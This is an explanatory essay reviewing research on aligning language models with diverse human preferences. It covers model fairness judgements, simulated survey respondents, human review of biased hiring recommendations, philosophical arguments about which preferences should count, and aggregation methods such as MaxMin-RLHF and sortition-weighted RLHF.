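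The models agreed with the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the small model Phi-4. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagreed with one another. If three in four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it agrees with only 75% of them. But disagreement among people doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Terra's result, because Phi-4 scored higher.

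Most of the models were stricter than people. For comparable divisions, when participants could see everyone's share, people called their own share acceptable 86% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 19% of the time. When a swap would help one side without hurting the other, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. Many people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

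A model that negotiated for someone could turn down a share that the person would have accepted. The models also agreed with people least where people were most divided, which is where a decision-maker would most want to know about the division. Training on the human answers did not fix this. Phi-4 improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and a second model, Gemma 3, became much less accurate on questions about swaps. These disagreements do not prove that the models are wrong about fairness, and Han and colleagues do not claim that any one standard is correct.

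### How well models estimate the spread of opinion

A decision-maker can ask a model how a population would answer, instead of asking for its own judgment. Researchers have tested this extensively because companies want to replace survey respondents with simulated ones.

How accurately a language model reports the spread of people's opinions depends heavily on how it is asked. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with the US General Social Survey and with World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The study asked the models either to play a person with a given profile and choose one answer, or to give the probability of each answer. It then measured the mismatch with the real spread of opinion, where 0 means identical. On the American survey, the mismatch was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for stated probabilities. On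 the international survey, asking for probabilities reduced the mismatch from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04, except with the smallest model, which mostly failed to give usable probabilities. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they generate samples of them.

A model's stated estimate of public opinion can contradict the answer it chooses. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict the views of particular countries. For 37% of questions, the answer a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it had to pick one. Good scores for stated estimates can be misleading, though. One model's estimates fitted Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although it had seen almost no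 Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly over the options, so vague estimates matched it well.

Models are much less reliable about which groups hold which views. Political outlook explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but Chen and colleagues found that it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. They also found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the group that appeared to hold a view most strongly was the wrong one in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A restaurant chain could get a reasonable estimate of overall demand for a vegan dish from such a model and still launch it in the wrong neighbourhoods.

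Newer models have not clearly improved at simulating survey respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answer a workplace psychology survey as if they were 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had taken it. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers reproduced the patterns in the real data. The best model scored 0.813, about the same as the 0.824 of a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers. In five of ten product lines, the newest model scored clearly lower than an earlier one, and in none did it score clearly higher. The score is a rough measure, since a second sample of 100 real employees scored lower than the best models.

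The closest test to the restaurant example is an experiment on instant noodles in *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It used unpublished records of Korean consumers' choices from 2010, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced how purchases changed between conditions reasonably well, but none predicted the spread of quantities better than a baseline that assumed the same spread in every condition. Some models that matched the average well did worse than this baseline, which a manager who checked only the averages would not notice.

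### Whether human review corrects a model

People often argue that a one-sided model does little harm when a person makes the final decision, since that person can supply what the model leaves out. Employers rely heavily on this arrangement. The University of Washington quotes a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Researchers there tested how well such review works. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds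 in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, participants therefore chose two men from one group and one from the other.

Every participant did the first round alone. In later rounds, participants saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had set how biased they were. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on tests of three real models. The whole experiment produced 1,526 usable rounds. The results for the eight better-paid occupations were as follows.

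| Recommendations | Share that went to White applicants | Probability that a participant favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Favour only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Favour only other applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without biased recommendations, participants chose evenly. When the bias was moderate, they reproduced it almost exactly, and when it was total, they resisted it only slightly. The pattern was similar for the lower-paid occupations. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions. In the better-paid occupations, recommendations that excluded White applicants made these participants about 45 points less likely to favour White applicants than they had been without help.

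The University of Washington's summary also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The evidence for this is weaker because, although the order of the tasks had an overall effect, none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant.

The four men were equally qualified, so following the recommendations never meant choosing a worse applicant. Participants might have resisted more if it had. Professional recruiters might also behave differently from paid volunteers with four minutes to decide, although past hiring experience made no detectable difference. The experiment is still a fair test of close decisions, in which a small bias can determine who gets an interview.

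Participants saw which applicants the system had picked but not how close the choice was. Someone who learned that the four men were almost tied, or that reviewers had disagreed about them, might have relied more on their own judgment. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether this information would make human review more independent.

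## Which preferences should count

Even if all five premises are true, the argument must also assume that a fair decision should reflect preferences. Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to choose between two applicants for a flat. One belongs to an ethnic minority and has never missed a rent payment. The other earns slightly more but has paid late twice. The developer trained the model on the choices of 100 raters. Thirty want to keep the minority out of the neighbourhood, so they always choose the other applicant. The remaining 70 look only at the applicants' finances and favour the minority applicant by 45 to 25.

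| Raters whose choices count | For the minority applicant | For the other applicant | Choice of a model that always follows the majority | How often preference matching picks the minority applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45 | 55 | Other applicant | 45% |
| The 70 who look at finances | 45 | 25 | Minority applicant | 64% |

The hostile raters reverse the majority's choice. Preference matching reduces their effect, but they still cut the applicant's chance from 64% to 45%. Because they are a minority of the raters, anyone who thinks overriding a minority is always unfair would have to defend their influence.

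### Preferences about how others should fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, and external preferences, which concern what other people should have. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he argues that external preferences should not count when a government tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible. He thinks this goal is attractive because it treats people as equals by weighing everyone's preferences only by their strength.

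Dworkin imagines that many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials try to satisfy this wish like any other, Sarah gets more than her share, much as if the constitution had given her preferences double weight. He also imagines a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Officials who weigh preferences equally do so because they believe nobody is entitled to less because of who they are. That belief gives them a reason to oppose the Nazi's wish, so they contradict themselves if they also try to fulfil it.

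Dworkin's charge of contradiction is stronger than he needs. An official could think the Nazi's theory is false and still count the Nazi's disappointment as a harm. But the argument does work against people who want models to reflect diverse preferences because everyone deserves equal respect. They cannot easily explain why equal respect requires giving weight to a wish to deny it to others.

The economist John Harsanyi reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He starts from the principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, then makes two corrections. The first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Some of the 30 raters may believe that minority tenants pay late, and accurate figures might change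 their minds. Others would want the minority excluded regardless of the figures. The second correction excludes their preferences by leaving out antisocial ones such as malice, envy and sadism. Harsanyi argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

Goodin explains in *Laundering preferences* (1986) why a theory based only on satisfying preferences needs some such correction. Without one, it cannot distinguish between a starving person's benefit from food and a sadist's benefit from cruelty.

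Dworkin excludes more preferences than Harsanyi does. A rater might favour the other applicant out of affection for people of the same background, with no ill will towards the minority. The result for the minority applicant is the same as if the rater were hostile. Dworkin would exclude that preference, as he excludes those of the people who love Sarah, but Harsanyi's list of hostile motives does not clearly cover it.

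#### Who does the filtering

Someone has to decide which preferences to leave out, and a comparison does not reveal a rater's motive. A rater who chose the higher-income applicant over the minority applicant may have been hostile to the minority or impressed by the income. Hostile raters can lie if the developer asks about their motives. A developer with wide discretion could also misuse it, for example by dismissing as "envy" the views of raters who want landlords to accept poorer tenants. Harsanyi admits that he has no general theory of which interests are legitimate and says that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

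Filtering also takes away some people's say. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences fails to treat the people who hold them as equals. Dworkin replies that ignoring a preference is different from discarding a vote. Discarding someone's only vote for Sarah would cheat them because they have no other vote, but if officials ignore someone's wish about Sarah, that person's other wishes still count.

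This reply is weaker for human feedback, because a comparison is much more like a vote. A hostile rater makes one choice between the two applicants, and deleting that choice also deletes the rater's view of late rent. To preserve the rater's legitimate views, the developer would have to ask about them separately, for instance how much two late payments should matter.

The best answer to the question of who filters is that preferences can be filtered without judging each rater's motives. Dworkin proposes rights as a practical substitute. One of them protects people from losing goods or opportunities because others think they should have less on account of who they are. Under such a rule, the developer has to make sure that belonging to the minority does not count against an applicant, whatever the raters wanted, but it does not need to identify the 30 hostile raters. The developer does not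 have to invent the rule either. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act has banned racial discrimination in renting since 1968, and legislators and courts have to defend their decisions about it in public.

A preference is harder to judge when its motives are mixed, as when a rater wants quiet neighbours and also dislikes the minority. Dworkin discusses a similar mixture among people who want to restrict public displays of pornography. He accepts restrictions with mixed motives only if the people restricted suffer no serious damage, even in their own eyes. Losing a home is serious damage, so by this test the developer should not let such a preference exclude anyone. The preference could still support a noise rule that applies to every tenant.

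*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes much further. It opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences at all, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction. The more preferences are excluded, the harder it is to settle who should decide which ones count. Many people can agree that ethnicity should not affect who gets a flat, but they would find it much harder to agree on which human aspirations a model should serve.

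### People who have learned to want little

Recruiting more raters from the minority may not protect it if years of refusals have changed what its members want. Suppose the agency's model also suggests flats to applicants, and raters from the minority mostly prefer suggestions in run-down blocks to those in better streets. A model that represents their preferences faithfully will keep suggesting run-down blocks to people like them.

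In another chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, the philosopher Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox would feel no loss if someone barred him from the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. In their introduction, Sen and Williams add that people under an oppressive regime may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom. They also suggest that a fair deal can be important to someone who does not specifically want one.

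Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes malnourished women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. If a developer had collected their preferences before the programme, a model trained on them might have learned that clean water was unimportant.

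#### Telling adaptation from a considered choice

Nussbaum recognises the objection that outsiders have no business telling people what they should want. A tenant may prefer a cheap flat in a run-down block because relatives live there, or because the low rent leaves money for other things. Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which is unintentional, from deliberately shaping one's own desires. Two tenants could therefore give identical comparisons, one out of resignation and the other out of a considered wish to live simply.

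Some people who accept little may want more but not expect to get it. A tenant may apply only in run-down blocks, for example, because they expect to be refused elsewhere. In *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of ordinary people's views, respondents considered a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to her situation, and they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and true to who she was. The survey cannot show that they were right, but it counts against treating everyone who adapts as confused.

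A developer can investigate part of this by asking raters which flat they would choose if every landlord had to accept them. If their answers change at once, they had wanted better flats but expected to be refused. If their answers stay the same, they could have a settled taste or an adaptive preference. Elster's test for distinguishing adaptation from learning takes longer. In his example, a farm worker who did not want to move to a city comes to prefer it after moving. If the worker returns to the countryside and comes to prefer it again, the preference was probably adapting to the situation. If the worker still prefers the city, they probably learned something from living there. The test is imperfect because addiction can also produce a lasting change.

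Nussbaum's own solution greatly reduces the need to diagnose anyone. She argues that governments should guarantee that people can live in certain ways and let them choose whether to do so. Under this approach, the letting agency would show every applicant all the flats they qualify for, including those in better streets, and let them apply where they like. Nussbaum also gives weight to what people think after a change. The village women were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

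People's later approval of a model's suggestions is weaker evidence if the model has influenced what they want. If it shows minority housing applicants only run-down blocks for years, they may stop considering anything else and rate those suggestions highly, making the model look successful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a developer who measures alignment only by how well a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot tell whether it respects people's agency or has shaped what they want.

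### Standards for a role

Both challenges treat raters' choices as expressions of what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is usually a misunderstanding. Developers typically ask raters how well an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, so the choices are evidence about that standard rather than the target themselves. Similarly, a dog show judge may prefer poodles and still give first prize to a terrier.

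On this view, a model with a social role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. The standards for screening tenants might be whether applicants can afford the rent and have looked after previous homes. A rater who marks down an applicant for belonging to a minority has applied these standards wrongly. The developer can correct that mistake without judging the rater's character, and can still count the rater's views on late payments.

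How well this describes real training depends on what the developer asked raters to do. If they were told to pick the applicant they preferred, they expressed a preference, whatever the developer does with it later. Raters may judge badly even when the instructions are clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments of harm will almost certainly cause harm.

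They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it. Where people disagree sharply, a developer might even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. That rule needs limits, because in the example of the flat, the strongest objection could come from a neighbour who hates the minority. A developer would also have to consider what each person stands to lose, and why. The paper's example of a veto is easier to defend. Most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably refuse, because the stories belong to them.

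#### Who sets the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, rather than developers setting them alone. They favour standards that the developer can justify to each person "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". *Positive Alignment* (2026) endorses this approach and calls for procedures that include stakeholders, so that the standards suit the context and prioritise fair outcomes.

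People may not agree on a standard. The 30 hostile raters, for example, will not accept one that lets the minority in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can often use standards people would agree to under suitable conditions, without waiting for an actual agreement. They also think people will agree on principles more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own. But tenant screening does affect outsiders, and for such cases Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer mainly the hope that people will negotiate at least minimal protections.

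The word "reasonably" also excludes many of the preferences that Dworkin and Harsanyi would filter out. An applicant can reject a rule of exclusion because it denies them a home for reasons unrelated to being a good tenant, while a hostile rater can say only that they don't want such people nearby. Most readers will find only the first objection reasonable, but they are relying on a view about equality that did not come from the negotiation. The proposal still improves on counting preferences, because it requires people to give reasons that others can examine.

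A bargain made under present conditions would not be enough. Applicants who expect to be refused everywhere might agree to pay a double deposit, and everyone might be better off than if those applicants got no flat. Even the less demanding version of the proposal therefore requires a fair starting position.

Preferences remain useful as information. Suppose the agency requires five years of local rent records. Applicants who recently arrived from abroad could point out that the rule excludes them however reliable they are, and the agency might then accept foreign records or a guarantor. The applicants' complaint would improve the standard by identifying a fault, even if only two of them made it.

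### When raters, users and applicants disagree

The agency, the raters, the applicants and the neighbours may all want different things from the model. It makes more sense to ask which questions each party has a good claim to decide than to add up all their preferences. The total would be arbitrary, since it would depend on how many raters the developer chose to recruit.

The agency is the user, so it can decide how long a report should be and how many applicants it wants to consider. Raters can judge whether a report is clear and follows the criteria. Applicants have the most to lose from a mistake and know which of their records are wrong or misleading, so they have a strong claim to influence the criteria and the appeals process. They cannot decide their own cases, because each of them wants the flat. Neighbours can reasonably ask for rules about noise or rubbish, but wanting a quiet street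 does not entitle them to choose its residents by ethnicity.

Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish pluralism in how developers make a model from pluralism in the values the model expresses, and they urge designers to explain why pluralism matters for each application. For tenant screening, there is a good case for involving a varied group of people in writing and checking the criteria, but a much weaker one for varied verdicts, which would give identical applicants different results.

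#### Why equal treatment does not depend on a vote

If the raters who look at finances always split in the same proportion, the minority applicant loses whenever more than about 22% of all raters are hostile. If the developer recruits ten hostile raters in 100 instead of 30, the applicant wins by 58 to 42 with the same income and rent record.

A right to equal treatment protects people from this dependence. Dworkin describes rights as trumps, meaning officials should respect them even when violating them would make the community as a whole better off. If the protection ended once hostility passed 22%, the minority would lose it in the places where they needed it most.

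The right also does not depend on having a majority in favor of it. Hart pointed out that liberals' preferences had helped to repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and asked how counting those preferences could have wronged anyone. Dworkin replies that the reformers justified repeal by appealing to justice, not to their own numbers. Their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported it, although Parliament would not then have changed the law. Similarly, if 90 of the 100 raters opposed discrimination, the applicant would be safer in practice, but the raters' opposition would not be the reason discrimination is wrong.

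Legal rights do depend on votes at some point, because legislatures vote on anti-discrimination laws. But legislators who vote on such a law are deciding what justice requires, and they can be wrong. They do not have to count hostility towards a minority as a reason to exclude it. A rater who chooses between two applicants has not considered what justice requires of landlords, and training a reward model on that choice counts any hostility behind it like any other preference.

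The right rules out ethnicity as a reason for rejection, but it does not settle whether two late payments outweigh a higher income. The 45–25 split among the other raters is useful evidence on that question, though records of which tenants later paid their rent would be better.

### Learning each person's preferences

To avoid overriding minorities, Gârbacea instead proposes that models learn each user's preferences rather than pool everyone's. Such a model could satisfy both people who prefer direct answers and people who prefer careful caveats. Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

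The proposal works well for advice to one person. Suppose two tenants ask how to explain a late payment to a landlord. One wants a two-sentence draft, and the other wants to understand the options first. The model can give each tenant what they want. Neither has any reason to care how it answers the other, so a vote between short and long answers would be pointless.

It is less clear how much people gain. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Kirk and colleagues used a test that measures something different and found only a small gain over training on pooled ratings.

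Gârbacea argues for what she calls bounded personalisation, in which models follow some individual preferences but not all. A model can freely adapt its style, level of detail and language. It needs safeguards, including transparency and user control, when it adapts to users' values or to vulnerable people. Accuracy, safety and the protection of third parties stay the same for everyone. For example, the model could help a landlord write a friendlier advertisement, but not one designed to put off the minority.

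Adaptive preferences are a problem even within these limits. A model that learns that a tenant always chooses run-down blocks may stop showing anything else, which would give the tenant fewer chances to reconsider. Gârbacea calls this danger value lock-in and suggests exposing users to a range of views and letting them inspect, correct and delete what the model has learned about them. In the tenant's case, the model could keep showing some better flats.

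#### One decision for several people

Personalisation cannot settle who gets the flat. A model that adapted to a hostile landlord would reject the minority applicant. If it adapted to the applicants, it would have to recommend both of them for a single home. It also could not give each neighbour a different new resident. Personalisation is no longer a Pareto improvement here, because whatever satisfies one person leaves another worse off.

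Gârbacea's limits exclude adaptation that harms third parties, which implies that the decision on an applicant has to follow a common standard. Someone has to set that standard, and she suggests transparent deliberation and processes that people can contest, as in legal systems that make rules for citizens with different values. Her position on binding decisions is close to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, although she starts from individual preferences and they start from social roles.

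The model could still personalise its style, for example by explaining its recommendation briefly to a busy agent and in more detail to a rejected applicant, or by writing to each in their own language. But even changes in style can do harm. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things a model can adapt, because in most conversations it mainly affects the user. In a screening report, an applicant could lose the flat because two late payments appear in the first line instead of the last. Developers therefore have to set the limits on personalisation separately for each use of a model.

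## Ways of aligning a model with several groups, and what they achieve

According to the argument, developers should align language models with the full range of human preferences. At least four training targets fit that description, so a developer who accepts the argument still has to choose among them.

### Four targets

Imagine that a council's advice service can answer questions about local taxes briefly, at medium length or in full. The residents fall into two groups, which benefit from these answers as follows.

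| Group | Share of residents | Short answer | Medium answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 70% | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Smaller | 30% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each target leads the model to behave differently. The last three columns give the average benefit per resident.

| Target | Definition | What the model does | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | Maximise the sum of each group's benefit times its share of the population | Always short | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
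| Worst-served group | Maximise the benefit of whichever group benefits least | Always medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Proportional influence | Give each answer as often as people rank it first | 70% short, 30% full | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Separate answers | Maximise each group's benefit on its own | Short for the larger group, full for the smaller | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The medium answer benefits the smaller group twice as much as proportional influence does. Proportional influence never produces that answer because nobody ranks it first. Separate answers are best for everyone, but they require that the model know who is asking and that one resident's answer not affect anyone else.

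The targets also require different information. To maximise average benefit or help the worst-served group, a developer has to compare one person's gain with another's, whereas proportional influence requires knowing only people's first choices.

### Averaging the groups' scores

Pooled training can miss the highest average benefit because comparisons don't show how much each person gains. A developer with a separate reward model for each group can instead score every answer with all of them and train on the average score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares this approach with others, including one that adjusts the groups' weights during training.

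They used questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and treated each country as a group. Gemma-2B, a small language model, ranked the possible answers to a question by how popular it expected them to be. A separate predictor for each country scored the ranking, and a central server combined the scores into one reward. The adaptive method gives more weight to countries with low scores in the past:

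weight of group g ∝ e^((1 − past score of g) / 0.1)

If two countries have past scores of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. When the countries' current scores are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

The table shows results for a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for putting options in the right position.

| Training reward | Average score over countries | Score of the worst-served country |
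|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest country's score only | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Adaptive weighting raised the average slightly but left the worst-served country a little worse off than plain averaging did. Srewa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it protects the worst-served groups. In their discussion they give 0.61 as the worst-served country's score, but in their results table 0.61 is the average.

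The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. When the model predicted proportions of opinion and training rewarded a close match, all three methods had an average error of 0.05 and an error of 0.06 for the worst-served country. Adaptive weighting may also have had little to correct, because it switches off when an index of equality between groups reaches 0.9, and plain averaging already scored 0.92 in the ranking test.

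### Helping the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains directly for the worst-served group. Mukherjee and colleagues explain how it works. The developer divides the raters into groups, using known labels or clustering people who choose alike, and fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. The language model then writes answers, every reward model scores them, and training raises the score of the group with the lowest average. If another group falls behind, training turns to that group. Formally, the method aims to

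maximise: the lowest group average of r(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where each group has its own r.

Finding the worst-served group requires scores on a common scale, which preference comparisons do not supply. If a developer adds 5 to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices, but that group may no longer count as the worst served. The developer therefore has to make the scales comparable in some other way.

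#### When the worst-served group is small

Each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF learns only from its own group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. If a group supplies 1% of all comparisons, its reward model therefore has about ten times the error it would have if the group had supplied all of them. Training may then raise the group's estimated score without giving its members what they want.

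SharedRep-RLHF, the alternative that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, uses the fact that groups often have some preferences in common. It learns a set of traits from everyone's comparisons, then learns how much weight each group puts on each trait:

group's score for an answer = sum over traits of (group's weight on the trait × amount of the trait in the answer)

For instance, if both groups value correct answers, the larger group's comparisons also help train the reward model to score correctness for the smaller group. The rest of the training follows MaxMin-RLHF.

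Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in win rate, a figure from a test on school mathematics problems with two simulated groups. Both groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the larger one mainly wanted brevity and the smaller one mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The win rate is how often a group's scoring formula gave the trained model's answer a higher score than the answer from a reference model trained on the true formulas.

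| Smaller group's share | Smaller group, MaxMin | Smaller group, SharedRep | Larger group, MaxMin | Larger group, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% |

The largest gain, 20.4 percentage points, came when the smaller group supplied 5% of the comparisons, but the larger group's win rate fell by almost 21 points. When the smaller group supplied 15% or more, it did better with MaxMin-RLHF. The MaxMin-RLHF results are also erratic, since the smaller group did much worse with 5% of the comparisons than with 1%. Training runs probably vary a good deal, so no single row is strong evidence.

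SharedRep-RLHF did better in a test on film reviews, where both groups wanted brevity and the smaller one also wanted positive reviews. When the smaller group supplied 1% of the comparisons, its average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and when it supplied 20%, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.73. The reference model scored 0.81 on the same scale. The larger group's average score also rose.

The gain was slight in a test on conversations with an assistant. The smaller group wanted only helpfulness, while the larger one cared mostly about harmlessness. When the smaller group's share was 1%, its win rate was 34% under SharedRep-RLHF and 33% under MaxMin-RLHF. SharedRep-RLHF is supposed to help the worst-served group (the "reward minority"), which in this test was the larger one. It lowered that group's average score from −0.12 to −0.33 but raised its win rate by two points.

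### Influence in proportion to size

A developer can make influence more proportional by changing who supplies the feedback or by changing how the model uses it.

#### Choosing raters by lottery

Some governments use a lottery to choose citizens' assemblies that resemble the population, a method called sortition. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied this method to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons.

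The quotas for the panel covered seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and were based on the US population. An algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 people that met the quotas. It sought to make the lowest individual chance of being chosen as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. People who matched on all seven characteristics had equal chances.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept everyone's comparisons and weighted each rater by the probability of being drawn. A rater who would be in half of the panels counts five times as much as one who would be in a tenth. The Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw.

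The researchers tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel version beat a version trained on the whole pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel version beat it in 52.0%.

Better representation may not explain most of the Hard Panel's advantage. On average over possible panels, both versions give demographic groups the same influence, yet the Hard Panel gained almost 12 points over an even split and the other version gained 2. The Hard Panel version used only 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons for the same number of training steps, so it repeated each one about ten times as often. To check whether this repetition explained the result, Sana and colleagues trained the Hard Panel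 version for fewer steps, and it still ranked first. But their main experiments used a single panel, so the result may partly depend on who was drawn.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, because the researchers recruited from PRISM's international pool to have enough people to choose from. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US sample. The quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas for older people and for Black people but include no older Black people.

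*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a conference version of the work, adds a second dataset and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel was more competitive where drawing a single panel discarded much higher-quality data.

Sortition changes whose comparisons count, but the later steps of training can still override the smaller side.

#### Committees of reward models

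Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a weighted committee of reward models. They call a committee pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer a short answer to a fuller one, models with 70% of the weight should score the short answer higher.

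The developer builds a committee of reward models, starting with one fitted to the proportions of raters who chose each answer. The developer then measures where the committee's split differs from the raters' split, trains another reward model to reduce those differences, and adjusts the weights of all the models. This continues until adding a model no longer helps. The developer does not need to know who the raters are, but several people must judge each pair of answers.

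A committee of reward models can match a divided population better than any one member can. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, a single model that ranks it higher gives it 100% of the vote, an error of 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. Two models that rank the answers differently can match the split exactly if they are weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Halpern and colleagues trained committees on four datasets, one with simulated raters. Committees of two to four members had a lower squared error than any single model could achieve by giving its whole vote to one answer, and the benefit levelled off at about six members.

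This comparison somewhat understates what single reward models can do, because their scores can also represent a 70–30 split as a probability. The committee's main advantage is that a developer can then train a separate language model on each member's scores. The system can choose one of these models at random according to its weight, show the user answers from all of them, or use the one that suits the user. Only the random choice gives groups influence in proportion to their size. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

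They also prove that a developer can remove members that disagree unusually often with the population while losing little calibration. That could exclude some extreme views, but the test measures only how unusual a view is, so a committee could drop a small religious group's harmless preferences and keep a prejudice that 30% of raters share.

#### What comparisons cannot reveal

Exact proportional influence requires knowing which answer each person likes best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that pooled comparisons do not always reveal this. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

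Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on how many people like each answer best. Anyone who likes an answer best will choose it over every alternative, so the share of people who like it best cannot exceed the lowest share of votes it gets against any alternative. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each answer and make the model's probability of giving that answer proportional to it.

In the council example, the limits are 70% for the short answer, 30% for the full answer and 30% for the medium answer, which loses to the short answer by 70 to 30. These limits add up to 130%, so the model gives the short answer 54% of the time and each of the others 23%. Each group's favourite gets only 77% of its proportional share because the medium answer, which is nobody's favourite, takes up the remaining probability. With only two options, the method is exactly proportional.

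In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues found that the new method made recommendations more proportional but less popular. They divided each film's share of recommendations by the share of people who liked it best, and used the lowest result as the proportionality score. A score of 1 means that every film got at least its proportional share. Standard training and Nash learning both scored 0, and people preferred their recommendations to a randomly chosen film about 77% to 78% of the time. The new method scored 0.49, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time.

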